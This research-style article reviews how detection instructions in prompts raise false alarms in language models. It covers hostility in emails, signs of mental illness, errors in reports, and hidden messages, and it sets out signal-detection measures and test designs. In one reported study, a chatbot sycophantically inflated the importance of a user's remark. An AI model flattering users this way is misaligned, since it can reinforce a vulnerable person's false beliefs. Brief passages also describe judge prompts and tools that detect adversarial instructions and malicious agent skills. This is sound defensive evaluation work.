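| 0.07% | 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 16 |
| 0.7% | 1% | 6,300 | 9,930 | 1.6 |
| 0.07% | 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 1.6 |

Most flags would be false in all three cases. For half the flags to be correct at OpenAI's estimate, the assistant could wrongly flag only about one in 1,600 users without signs.

A false alarm rate far below 1% may be achievable. If OpenAI's estimate is simply the share of users that its method flagged, the method flagged fewer than one user in 1,000, so its false alarm rate must have been that low. The method could still have missed many people who were ill.

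Telling an assistant to stay vigilant throughout a conversation makes it harder to keep false alarms rare, because every message is another chance for one. If the assistant had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each of 50 messages, it would flag about 5% of users without signs by the end. In practice, the errors would probably be concentrated among users who write in an unusual way, so fewer people would be affected, but those people might get repeated warnings.

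A study by Moore and colleagues gives a real example of how rare cases reduce precision. They had a Gemini model label the messages and rate each match from 0 to 10. For suicidal and violent thoughts, they counted only ratings of nine or more. Two researchers then checked every message given either label. They agreed with 69 of the 81 labels for suicidal thoughts, a precision of 85%, but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts, or 62%.

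If about half of the messages came from users, the 51 false labels for violence are about one in every 4,000 harmless user messages. Even so, almost four in ten violence labels were wrong, because violent thoughts were so rare. The researchers did not check every unlabelled message, so these figures don't measure how many real cases the model missed. Telling role-play from what users really meant was a persistent difficulty, and a chat assistant would face it too.

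Some apparent false alarms may be cases on which reasonable people would differ. On a sample covering all 28 of the study's labels, the researchers agreed with each other only moderately well, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.57.

As with reports from child witnesses, whether 16 false flags for each true one is acceptable depends on what happens next. Anthropic's instruction asks the assistant to avoid reinforcing the beliefs of a user who may be losing touch with reality, and to tell the user about its concern. If the user is healthy, withholding agreement does little harm, though they may miss some praise for a business plan. Telling them that they may be losing touch with reality can hurt them or make them less willing to listen to a later, justified warning. An assistant could therefore reasonably require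 much more evidence before expressing concern than before withholding agreement.

### When users ask for hidden messages

Users can also give a chatbot a detection instruction by asking it to find hidden messages in everyday things. For example, someone might ask what message the number plates he passes on the way to work hold for him. Like "Where is the insult?", this question assumes that there is something to find. A model can always invent a message, because any few letters and digits can stand for a name or a date.

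A false alarm of this kind could do more harm than a mistaken report about a colleague's email. A person who already believes that strangers are sending him messages may take the model's answer as confirmation, and the answer may give him new details to believe. A sycophantic model is especially likely to provide such details.

In Moore and colleagues' study, the closest category to finding hidden messages covers replies in which a chatbot attributes great importance to what a user has said. The study has no category for hidden messages themselves, so it can't show how often chatbots find them. In one conversation, a user returned to the idea that an AI's inability to feel stillness might mean that it wasn't sentient. The chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy", adding importance to a remark that had a plain meaning. Longer conversations tended to follow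 such replies, though that doesn't prove that the replies kept users talking.

An instruction to watch for illness is more justified here than in most conversations, because the request itself is some evidence that the user has lost touch with reality. That evidence is weak, since a novelist, a puzzle-setter or someone who enjoys numerology might make the same request.

The system prompt of 31 July 2025 gave Claude a way to answer all of them. It said Claude could discuss symbolic interpretations but should make clear that they were not literally true. Claude could then explain what a numerologist would make of a number plate and add that the letters and digits identify a vehicle and aren't a message to anyone. This approach has an advantage over watching for symptoms, because Claude can give the same answer without deciding whether the user is ill. Anthropic left this paragraph out of the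 prompt for Sonnet 4.5 two months later.

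## Which instruction designs limit false detections?

Leaving out a detection instruction is the surest way to avoid the false alarms it causes, but the model then misses the real cases the instruction would have caught. Developers can use eight designs to keep more of those cases. Researchers have tested some of these designs, though rarely on anything like a private message, and the rest are plausible but untested.

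| Design | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Neutral or two-sided wording | Tested; the effect depends on the exact wording |
| An open question before a specific one | Plausible; related evidence only |
| Permission to find nothing | Tested, but only on harmless posts |
| A quotation and an innocent reading | Plausible; related evidence only |
| A second pass over each finding | Tested on real documents |
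| Stating the base rate or the cost of false alarms | Tested; can cost many hits |
| Supplying the situation and purpose | Tested for accuracy, not for false alarms |
| Scores with a threshold set afterwards | Partly tested, on a different task |

### Neutral wording

The instruction "Find the hostility in this message" implies that the message is hostile. A two-sided question such as "Is this message hostile, friendly or neither?" should cause fewer false detections because the model can give a harmless answer as easily as the hostile one.

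*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) comes close to a direct test. It compared three prompts that asked a judge model to find errors in written chains of reasoning. With a generic prompt, the judge found 31% of omissions, where the chain left out something it needed. A second prompt defined three types of error (omission, contradiction and hallucination) and asked which, if any, was present. With this prompt, the judge found 79% of omissions with no increase in false alarms. With a third prompt that targeted only omissions, it found 90%, but its false alarm rate on error-free chains rose from 20% to 50%, and it got worse at finding the other two types of error. Sensitivity to omissions (d'), calculated here from these rates, fell from about 1.65 with the second prompt to 1.28 with the third.

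The second prompt is also a detection instruction, so naming what to look for isn't harmful in itself. The problem arose when the prompt pointed the judge at a single type of error, which the judge then seems to have applied too widely. If the same holds for tone, which is an extrapolation, a hostility prompt could avoid this by also listing other tones, such as haste, relief and friendly teasing. False alarms did go up when Srivastav and colleagues gave judges a list of ten kinds of manipulation, but that list included no innocent alternatives.

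A model given a neutral request may not look very hard, and can miss real errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed scientific manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. They found 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review and 22.2% when the prompt stressed verification. These figures don't include false reports, which the second prompt may also have increased.

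A prompt should also leave out any expected number of findings. Yang's proofreading experiment showed that several models report whatever number of errors is in the prompt. Telling the models the true number raised their score for matching the count by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

Expert roles may be risky for a similar reason. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) asked models to explain messages from cybercrime communities. It did not cast the model as a security analyst, out of concern that the role might lead the model to read malice into ambiguous phrases. The paper did not test whether the role has this effect, so the choice is only an example of practice.

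The order of the options can bias even a two-sided question towards one answer. In Laubrock's authorship test, one small model, OLMo 2 before its chat training, called 89% of short messages AI-written with one order and none with the other. Across all models, reversing the options shifted the criterion (c) by 0.78 on average. Asking in both orders and averaging the results removes this effect but doubles the number of requests.

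### An open question first

A developer could ask a model "What is the writer saying, and what stands out about how they say it?" before asking "Is any of it hostile to the recipient?" The first answer records how the model interpreted the message before the developer mentioned hostility, and a reader can compare it with the second. The NICHD protocol for interviewing children also puts open questions before specific ones.

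The most relevant experiment used a much more unusual task. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could tell that someone had interfered with its processing. They added a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as bread or death, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the start of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model about it. One version of the question named the mechanism: "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" A vaguer version was whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" at that moment.

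The researchers scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which averages the hit rate and the share of harmless cases that the model correctly passes:

balanced accuracy = ½ [H + (1 − F)]

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, however rare the real cases are.

The vague question scored 68% without a background document and between 72% and 84% with one. The highest score came with a document of meaningless filler text in mock Latin. The question that named the mechanism scored 50.1% without a document, because the model almost always answered no. Adding a document that explained how a model might detect such interference raised the score to 69.6%, with a hit rate of 39.9% and a false alarm rate of 0.8%.

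This result is only weak evidence that open-ended questions limit false detections. The vague question still required a yes or no, and the researchers never asked it before the specific one. The specific question did badly because of misses, not false alarms. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning injected thoughts may trigger a trained habit of denying inner states, which wouldn't apply to a question about someone else's email. The pattern also varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B scored 75.2% when the question named the mechanism and no document accompanied it.

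One document, a poetic text, urged the reader to trust whatever stands out. When it accompanied the specific question, Qwen gave "yes" a 47% probability even though nobody had inserted anything. The explanatory document that helped Qwen raised Llama's false alarm rate to 97%. False alarms might also increase when a prompt first argues at length that hidden hostility exists and that a careful reader can sense it.

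If a developer asks for an open reading first, the model should still have the original message when it gives its verdict. In *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (Zhou, 2026), models classified ironic Chinese posts as toxic, discriminatory or misleading. When the posts were first rewritten in formal language, the error rate rose by 22 percentage points, although the rewriting mostly preserved their meaning. A neutral summary could lose an email's tone in the same way.

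### Permission to find nothing

An instruction can explicitly allow the model to report that it found nothing, as in "If nothing in the message is hostile, answer 'none found'. This is a common and acceptable answer." This should reduce false detections because models often go along with a false premise when the required format leaves no room to correct it.

Zhou had four models label 80 harmless posts written in a mocking, ironic style. When the only options were toxicity, group discrimination and suspected misinformation, the models wrongly applied one of these labels in 83.6% of cases. Adding a "benign" label to the options cut this to 60.2%.

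Some of that improvement was almost guaranteed, since false alarms are hard to avoid on a form without a harmless answer. The remaining 60% false-alarm rate is more informative, because it shows that the models usually accused a post's writer of something even when they could easily label the post harmless. The comparison used only harmless posts, so it doesn't show whether the extra label also caused models to excuse harmful ones.

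The options on the form can also increase false detections. When Yang and Wang added a "flawed" label and asked models to name the defect, the models rejected more valid engineering problems. A form should therefore give the harmless answer at least as much room as the harmful ones.

*PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that explicitly allows a judge model to find nothing. The judge must pick out any instructions in a list that serve an attacker or a concealed goal, and return an empty list if there are none. The prompt also includes the line "Do NOT invent adversarial intent that isn't there." It addresses one likely source of false alarms by stating that an ordinary role such as "act as a neutral fitness consultant" is not evidence of deception.

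The judge agreed with human labels on 98.9% of the instructions in a set of 50 examples. But Gressel and colleagues did not test the prompt without the warning, so the warning may not have contributed to this agreement. The same prompt instructs the judge to include borderline cases when uncertain, which probably lowers the amount of evidence it needs to report a detection.

Specific guidance seems to reduce errors more than a general reminder to be careful. When Zhou told models to judge ironic posts by what the writer really meant, errors fell by about 10 percentage points. A general reminder reduced them by only 2 points, which could be due to chance. Although the specific instruction told models to look past the literal words, false alarms on the harmless posts rose by only about 3 points, which could also be due to chance. With 80 posts, the test could have missed a small real increase.

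### A quotation and an innocent reading

A developer could write, "Copy the exact words that suggest hostility. Then give the most likely innocent reading of those words, and say what in the message counts against it." Copying the words ties the finding to something the sender wrote, and giving an innocent reading makes the model consider what a friendly or busy person might have meant by them.

Requiring the model to quote the words behind each detection could plausibly limit false detections, but the evidence for this is indirect. A simple program can check whether the quoted words appear in the message, which would catch invented quotations. But the model could still quote a word such as "finally" correctly and misread it.

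Asking for evidence is also risky on its own. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi found that models sometimes invent it, so the instruction has to allow the model to quote nothing when it finds no evidence.

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn used a five-step prompt to detect antisemitism, which had models look for innocent explanations as well as hidden tones. This is the closest evidence on whether asking for innocent explanations helps. Scores improved, but the prompt changed several things at once, so the request for innocent explanations may not have caused the improvement.

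Asking for a single interpretation probably isn't enough to limit false detections. Wang and colleagues asked models to imagine only the most likely situation behind harmless comments the models had flagged. The models might also have produced a friendly situation if asked. If a model finds both situations convincing, it probably doesn't know which is right, as in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's trivia experiment.

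Instructions that limit false detections will probably also make models miss some real hostility. Almost any veiled insult has an innocent reading, which is why people use veiled insults. One of the models that Srivastav and colleagues tested often raised correct suspicions in its reasoning and then dismissed them. A model also can't quote hostility that consists of an omission, as when a manager thanks everyone on a team except one person.

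### A second pass

A developer can have a model find possible problems first and then re-examine each one in a separate request. The second request might read: "Here is a message and one phrase from it. Taking the whole message into account, does the phrase express hostility to the recipient, or something else?" The first request can then flag doubtful cases, since the second can remove false detections before a person sees them.

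In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared three procedures for finding errors in 1,000 real radiology reports. The simplest used one prompt that told OpenAI's o3 model to find errors and check for false positives in the same response. In the second, a small model first removed irrelevant text such as page headers. The third also split o3's work into two requests, one to list possible errors and another to check each against the full report. Doctors then reviewed every report that remained flagged. The number flagged by the second procedure is calculated here from the published costs.

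| Procedure | Reports flagged | Real errors | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 192 | 12 | 180 | 6.3% |
| Irrelevant text removed first | 164 | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| Separate check added | 88 | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

The separate check halved the false alarms with no net loss in real errors detected. The single prompt also told the model to check for false positives, so the benefit seems to come from checking in a separate request. Many false alarms arose because the model compared sentences word by word. The second pass could recognize that two seemingly conflicting phrases were both acceptable in ordinary radiology.

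The procedure also cut model fees from $9.72 to $5.58 per 1,000 reports, because the small model had shortened the text and the check ran only on flagged reports. The total cost, including human reviews at $3 each, fell from about $586 to $270.

The doctors reviewed only flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors all three procedures missed. More than five in six flags were still false. The full procedure's precision was only 8.1% when o4-mini, a smaller model, replaced o3. The full procedure also had the highest precision on two other collections of reports, but those differences could be due to chance.

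*ZeroFalse* (2025) also suggests that the checker has to be a capable model. It used language models to check warnings from programs that scan code for security flaws. Larger models dismissed many false warnings while keeping the real ones, but smaller models dismissed more real flaws.

A checker can also dismiss too many findings. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) studied tools that look for malicious code and instructions in "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. The researchers identified common causes of error in these tools and added guidance about them to one tool's prompt. False alarms fell in every test, but in some tests the tool also missed more malicious skills. For one model, the extra misses outweighed the drop in false alarms, and its F1 score fell from 0.445 to 0.402. The researchers recommend re-examining a finding before either reporting it or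 dismissing it as harmless.

Using a different model for the second pass introduces new errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) sorted 1,995 false positives from reviews in which one model checked another's work. About 9% came from the reviewer relying on its own training data. In most of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent, perhaps because the data didn't cover it. The paper sorted the false positives using unvalidated keywords, so the share is approximate.

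The checker probably shouldn't see the first model's explanation. Cai and colleagues found that a plausible justification made judges more likely to accept a wrong answer. Giving the checker only the quoted phrase and the full message avoids this, though the checker can still infer that the phrase was found suspicious.

A second pass may also help less with detecting hostility in emails than with finding contradictions in radiology reports. A radiology report usually contains enough information to settle whether two of its statements conflict, but rereading an email may only repeat the first guess.

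### Stating the base rate or the cost

Prompt writers can state how rare the target is, as in "About 2 in 100 of these messages are hostile", or what harm a mistake can do, as in "A false report can damage an innocent person's reputation." Either statement gives the model a reason to require more evidence.

Both kinds of statement reduce false detections, but their effect is hard to control. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, the reminder about delays prevented about as many hits as false alarms, though models that were better at the task might have lost fewer hits.

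Laubrock also compared the models' reactions to a stated base rate with an ideal one. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" for every text by the same factor:

(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 16

Before chat training, the six models reacted too little, multiplying the odds by between 1.2 and 4. After training, five of the six reacted too much, by factors of about 39 to more than 50,000. For one trained model, Gemma 3 4B, the effect was far smaller when the sentence gave the share of human texts first. These are small open models, and their answer probabilities may not represent real degrees of belief. Still, a model told that only 2% of messages are hostile might almost entirely stop reporting hostility.

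A stricter criterion can be worthwhile even if the model gets no better at telling real cases from harmless ones. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), models checked worked solutions for mistakes. When the prompt included an earlier episode of finding and repairing errors, the share of real mistakes that three models caught fell by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, while their false alarm rates fell several times as much. Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of model and wording, though reliably in only six. There was no reliable gain in any combination in d', which measures how well a model tells flawed solutions from correct ones regardless of how strict it is.

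Balanced accuracy can rise without a gain in d' if the original cut-off was poorly set. These models had been too ready to report mistakes. The researchers read 50 of one model's original false alarms and judged about four in five to be fabrications, so the model lost little by dropping them. The shift came from earlier material in the prompt, not from a statement about the consequences of errors, but it shows that a stricter cut-off can help when a model reports mistakes too readily.

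### Supplying the situation and purpose

The prompt can include facts about the situation behind a message, such as "The recipient promised the file on Monday. It arrived on Wednesday because the upload failed twice. The sender is confirming that it came through." These facts could explain why the sender wrote "finally" without feeling resentful. Other facts could show that a message is hostile, so this design may improve the model's sensitivity (how well it distinguishes hostile messages from harmless ones) and not just change its criterion (how readily it reports hostility).

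In *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026) had three small models classify tweets about natural disasters after first stating the writer's goal or summarizing the tweet. One tweet addressed anyone whose horses needed shelter from a wildfire and gave a link. Llama 3 initially classified it as a request for help, but correctly classified it as an offer after stating that the writer wanted to connect horse owners with shelter.

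Stating the goal at the start raised Llama 3's macro-F1 score on tweets about that fire from 80.8 to 88.7. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Scores rose for all three models on all four English collections. By contrast, telling models to remove bias from their answers and try again helped one model and made another worse.

The experiment doesn't measure false alarms, and neither asking for help nor offering it is an accusation. The models also worked out the goals from the tweets alone, so the goals added no new facts. With a curt email, a model might guess that the sender's goal was to complain and then treat that guess as evidence. The background notes in Brook and Markov's experiment caused false alarms in a similar way.

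Giving the model information from outside the message is safer, though it doesn't help every model. Chen and colleagues sharply reduced wrongful rejections just by labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described. *ZeroFalse* compared a prompt containing only a warning and a code excerpt with a fuller one that traced how data moved through the program and gave guidance on the type of flaw. The fuller prompt made a few models, including DeepSeek-R1, slightly worse.

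Gathering context takes time and may expose private correspondence. The person supplying it may also include the answer with the facts, by writing "she has been cold to me since the file was late" instead of "the file was two days late."

### Scores instead of verdicts

The last design asks the model for a number, for example "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the sender meant to be hostile?" The developer then chooses the score above which the system reports a message, and can change that threshold without running the model again. When the threshold is left to the prompt, wording affects it unpredictably.

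Scores can contain information that yes-or-no answers lose. In a pilot experiment, Laubrock asked four commercial models which German chat messages an AI had written. No model labeled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI under any prompt. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked AI-written messages above human ones with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, where 0.5 is chance. A suitable threshold could have turned those ratings into a useful detector. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, tended to rank human messages above AI-written ones, with an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, and no threshold would fix that ordering.

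Some confidence scores are nearly useless for identifying errors. In the restaurant study, one model was about as confident in its wrongful rejections as in its correct acceptances. Severity labels are also a weak guide to whether a defect is real. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reviewers labelled 70% of real defects "major" or "critical", but also 55% of false ones.

Even with good scores, reducing false alarms increases misses. The next table uses the invented mailbox again, with 20 hostile messages in 1,000 and a model whose d' is 2.12. The last row shows the results when the system reports only messages that are more likely than not to be hostile.

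| Threshold | Hostile messages reported | Harmless messages reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 18 | 196 | 8.4% |
| Low | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| High | 10 | 17 | 37% |
| More likely hostile than not | 4 | 2 | 70% |

For most of its flags to be correct, this fairly accurate model has to miss 16 of the 20 hostile messages. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar problem with real tools that check scientific papers for fabricated references. If 2% of references were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the fabricated references, but at the same 2% rate, fewer than 3% of the references they flagged would be fabricated. When real cases are this rare, a tool that misses more of them but rarely raises a false alarm is usually more useful.

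### Rewriting a prompt

Someone who is worried about a colleague's email might write this:

> You are an expert in passive aggression. This email from my colleague contains hidden hostility. Quote the three most hostile phrases, explain what she really means and rate the severity from 1 to 10. When in doubt, flag it.

A better version uses three requests. The first includes the email and the known facts:

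> Here is an email, followed by background on what was due, when it arrived and how these two people usually write to each other. What is the sender saying, and what stands out about how she says it?

The second continues the same conversation:

> Is the email friendly, neutral, hurried, annoyed about the situation, hostile to the recipient, or impossible to judge? "Hostile" means the sender intends to belittle, blame or threaten the recipient. Brevity or a lack of warmth is not enough. If any words suggest hostility, copy them exactly, give the most likely innocent reading and say what counts against that reading. If none do, write "none found". Then estimate how likely the email is to be hostile, from 0 to 100.

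If the estimate is above a threshold chosen in advance, the third request goes to a new conversation, along with the email, the facts and the quoted words:

> Given the whole email and the facts, do the quoted words express hostility to the recipient or something else, or is it impossible to tell?

Nobody has tested this combination, and the evidence for its parts varies.

The new version drops the expert role because that role might encourage the model to find what the expert specializes in. It also drops the claim that the email contains hostility and instead asks a question with several possible answers. It lists the harmless answers first, so a careful user would repeat the request with the order reversed.

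The rewrite drops the demand for three phrases because several models supply however many findings a prompt mentions. It also drops the request to explain what the colleague "really means", which assumes that her words conceal something and encourages the model to make up a reason. The rewrite asks for evidence only if there is some, and makes it acceptable to report none.

The definition separates hostility towards a person from annoyance about a late file. Definitions affected false alarms unpredictably in the hate speech experiments, so this one could need adjusting for a particular model. Without the sentence about brevity, a model may count missing warmth as evidence of ill will.

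The old severity scale started at 1, so even a friendly email would have received a score for hostility. The new scale measures likelihood and starts at 0. A threshold on this scale replaces the rule "When in doubt, flag it". In the experiment on refusals, a rule of that kind lowered the criterion. The rewrite doesn't mention how rare hostility is, because models can overreact to a stated base rate. The user can raise the threshold to allow for rarity instead.

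The third request leaves out the first model's explanation so that it can't influence the checker's answer. If the email were "Thanks for finally sending this", the checker would receive the word "finally", the whole email and the fact that the upload had failed twice. It could reasonably answer that the word expresses relief, or that it is impossible to tell.

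## How can a detection instruction be tested before it is used?

Nobody has tested the rewritten email prompt, or most prompts that people write for their own use. The basic test is to give a model the same messages with and without the detection instruction and count what it reports. Choosing the messages takes most of the effort.

### Choosing the messages

The harmless messages used as controls should resemble the hostile ones in topic, length and tone. If the harmless messages are all cheerful thank-you notes and the hostile ones are all about missed deadlines, a model can score well by flagging every mention of a deadline. The same model will mostly raise false alarms in an office where most messages about deadlines are friendly.

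The tester can ask volunteers to write messages with a set meaning, so that what each sender meant is known. For example, a volunteer could thank a colleague for a late file twice, once as someone pleased to have it and once as someone hiding annoyance. Invented messages may be too easy, as the invented reports of Jewish community events were for GPT-4o. The set should therefore also include some real messages that both sender and recipient describe as friendly.

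*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model uses the facts it receives by asking whether it is wise to use a humidifier, first in a very dry room and then in a dangerously wet one. The model needs the same knowledge both times, and only the state of the room changes the answer. A tester could similarly pair "Thanks for finally sending this" with an account of a failed upload, and then with an account of a long feud. A model that gives the same answer to both is probably ignoring the background.

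Items labelled as clean often contain errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as faithful to their sources. A model flagged possible errors, and people who checked them confirmed real errors in 128 of the summaries. Scored against the original labels, a perfect detector would have had a false alarm rate of about 26%. The researchers also dropped 181 examples from their wider collection because annotators could not decide whether a flagged error was real.

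People will disagree about hostility more than about facts, so several readers should judge each message without seeing the model's answer. For *M-GATE*, a benchmark of grammar and translation, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had two linguists review every candidate sentence and discarded any that either linguist objected to. About 83% remained. In a test of tone, discarding every disputed message would leave messages that are easier to judge than those in a real mailbox. A tester can instead keep the disputed messages in a separate group. This group has no false alarm rate because the readers don't agree on the right answers, but the tester can count how often each prompt leads the model to call a disputed message hostile.

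The test set should include ordinary cases as well as trick ones. Burkert and colleagues chose sentences that had fooled other models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on them, compared with 0.94 on ordinary sentences. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Running both prompts

The neutral prompt and the detection prompt should offer the same possible answers in the same format, so that only the instruction differs. Each message needs a new conversation. The tester then calculates the hit rate, false alarm rate, d' and c for each prompt, using the formulas given at the start. Those formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so researchers commonly adjust the counts slightly, as *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) does in a study of how a model assesses damaged buildings:

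H = (hits + 0.5) ÷ (hostile messages + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) ÷ (harmless messages + 1)

As the mailbox example showed, a test set with many hostile messages flatters a suspicious prompt, so the tester should convert the results to the precision expected in real use, where b is the base rate of hostile messages:

precision = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

A test needs more than one prompt of each kind, because some of the difference in results may come from incidental wording or chance. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 models judge each item four times, twice with one wording and twice with another that asked for the same thing. The effect of rewording is the model's rate of agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its rate across the two wordings. If a model repeats its verdict 98% of the time on the same prompt and 90% after rewording, the rewording accounts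 for about eight percentage points of the disagreement.

This subtraction can make an erratic model look stable, because its self-agreement is already low and cannot fall much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion when self-agreement is below 90%. Self-agreement varies widely between models. In the restaurant study by Chen and colleagues, two Claude Opus models changed their verdict across three identical runs in about 1% of cases, while MiniMax M2.5 did so in 17%.

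Reversing a question can also show whether a model is biased toward one answer. "Is this message hostile?" and "Is this message free of hostility?" should get opposite answers, but a model biased toward "no" will answer "no" to both. When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions for 16 models, the apparent caution of four turned out to be mostly a bias toward "no", while the other twelve were still cautious.

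Any later change to the model, the prompt or the answer format calls for a new test.

### How many clean messages are enough?

Small sets of clean controls can be misleading. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026) asked five models to explain 90 database queries and flag any errors, using a prompt that named some faults to look for. Only 15 of the queries were correct and so served as clean controls. DeepSeek-R1 70B wrongly flagged seven of them (47%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet five, o1-preview one, and the other two models none.

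None of these differences was statistically significant, although they look large. The researchers' 95% confidence intervals mean that a model with no false alarms in 15 queries could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 20%, and DeepSeek-R1's could be anywhere from 25% to 70%.

When a model raises no false alarms at all, a shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper limit. A model with a true false alarm rate of p gets through n clean messages without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

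highest plausible false alarm rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a test on 300 clean messages produces no false alarms, the actual false alarm rate could still be about 1%. If 2% of messages are hostile and the model catches 80% of them, a 1% false alarm rate means that 38% of the messages it reports are clean.

Only different messages count towards n. Running 100 messages three times shows how consistent the model is, but it doesn't replace 200 new messages.

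Comparing two prompts takes fewer messages than measuring either one precisely, because both are tested on the same messages. Pusch and colleagues compared models with McNemar's test, which counts only the items on which two judges differ. If the instruction has no effect, about half of the changed verdicts should go each way. If 20 harmless messages change from "harmless" to "hostile" and only one changes the other way, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

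### Checking the reasons

A model can correctly flag a text as hostile but invent the reason, so the tester should also record how many hits identify the words that carry the hostility. Chen and colleagues call these "right-reason hits". Someone who knows which words the writer meant as hostile can usually score them quickly.

The repair test checks the same thing without relying on the model's explanation. The tester corrects the real error and asks the model again. If the model still reports an error, the report is a false alarm. Burkert and colleagues suggest this test to the linguists who wrote their benchmark's sentences, for cases where a model might be flagging a sentence for the wrong reason. A linguist who finds a false alarm this way can submit the corrected sentence as a clean item. The benchmark doesn't score models on the repair test, so there are no figures on how often models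 fail it.

To test an instruction for detecting hostile tone, suppose a message reads "Thanks for finally sending this. I was starting to think you'd forgotten how email works." The writer meant the first sentence sincerely and the second as an insult, so the tester deletes the second. If the model still reports hostility, the word "finally" probably contributed to its original report. If the model no longer reports hostility, the deleted sentence mattered, although the message also became shorter. Deleting a harmless sentence of similar length from another copy would show whether length made the difference.

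The tester should also read the false alarms and sort them by cause. Chen and colleagues sorted 934 wrongful rejections into four groups: those where the checker couldn't connect the evidence to a restaurant, those where it required positive proof, those where it cited real contrary evidence, and all others. Two models did the sorting, and two people independently sorted 103 of the cases without seeing the models' labels. Agreement was 0.87 between the two people and 0.71 to 0.76 between the people and the models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

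A tester can't assume that adding a sentence to the prompt will stop a model from treating missing warmth as hostility. In a similar case, Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models often reported details missing from a summary as errors, even though the prompt told them to check only what the summary stated.

### Null tests

A null test gives a judge a case built to contain nothing to find. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two answers was better and sometimes supplied the same answer twice. When the answers were identical, the only correct verdict was a tie. They call any other verdict in those cases "dark current", after the small current a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

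The equivalent test for tone is to show a model the same message twice and ask which copy is more hostile. This suits prompts that compare messages. A prompt that judges one message at a time can be tested with clean controls instead.

Blank messages are a poor substitute for ordinary text in these tests. Llama 3.1 8B correctly declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but it picked a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or blank messages. Pooling the results would have suggested that it invents preferences two-thirds of the time.

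A judge that always answers "tie" will pass a null test, so passing one isn't enough. In the main experiment, two models had no false preferences in 102 pairs of identical answers, with either a neutral or a stricter prompt. But when one answer was better according to the benchmark, the stricter prompt lowered Qwen2.5-32B's success rate from 82% to 59% and Qwen3.6-35B's from 87% to 79%. Two other models lost less than three percentage points on the same items.

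A smaller experiment compared answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements. The stricter prompt cut how often Qwen2.5-32B wrongly preferred one from 26% to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the prompt also cut the share of correct choices from 94% to 50%. Usami and colleagues warn that a stricter prompt may reduce false reports by changing the model's threshold for reporting a difference, by making it worse at detecting differences, or both, and that their data can't distinguish these explanations.

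Confidence ratings can help because each rating works as an additional cut-off, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains. For each prompt, the tester can plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every rating. If the two curves coincide, the stricter prompt has only moved the threshold. If the stricter prompt's curve is lower, the model has become worse at telling the cases apart. A statistically insignificant difference doesn't prove that this ability stayed the same, especially in a small test.

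### A questionnaire about hostile intentions

Psychologists already have material for measuring hostile readings in people. The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire describes 15 unpleasant social situations, five deliberate, five accidental and five unclear. In one, the reader walks past a group of teenagers and hears them laugh. Respondents explain why the others acted as they did, say how they would respond, and rate how angry they would feel, how much they would blame the others and how intentional the act seemed.

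Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, trained models to score people's written answers, but did not test how the models themselves would read the questionnaire's situations. A tester could do that by giving a model the same situations under a neutral instruction and under a detection instruction. The accidental situations would serve as controls, since they contain no hostile intent to find. The unclear ones have no right answer, but higher hostility scores under the detection instruction would show that it had changed the model's reading. Trained human raters agreed fairly well when scoring written answers for hostility (0.80, where 1 is perfect), so the scoring is workable.

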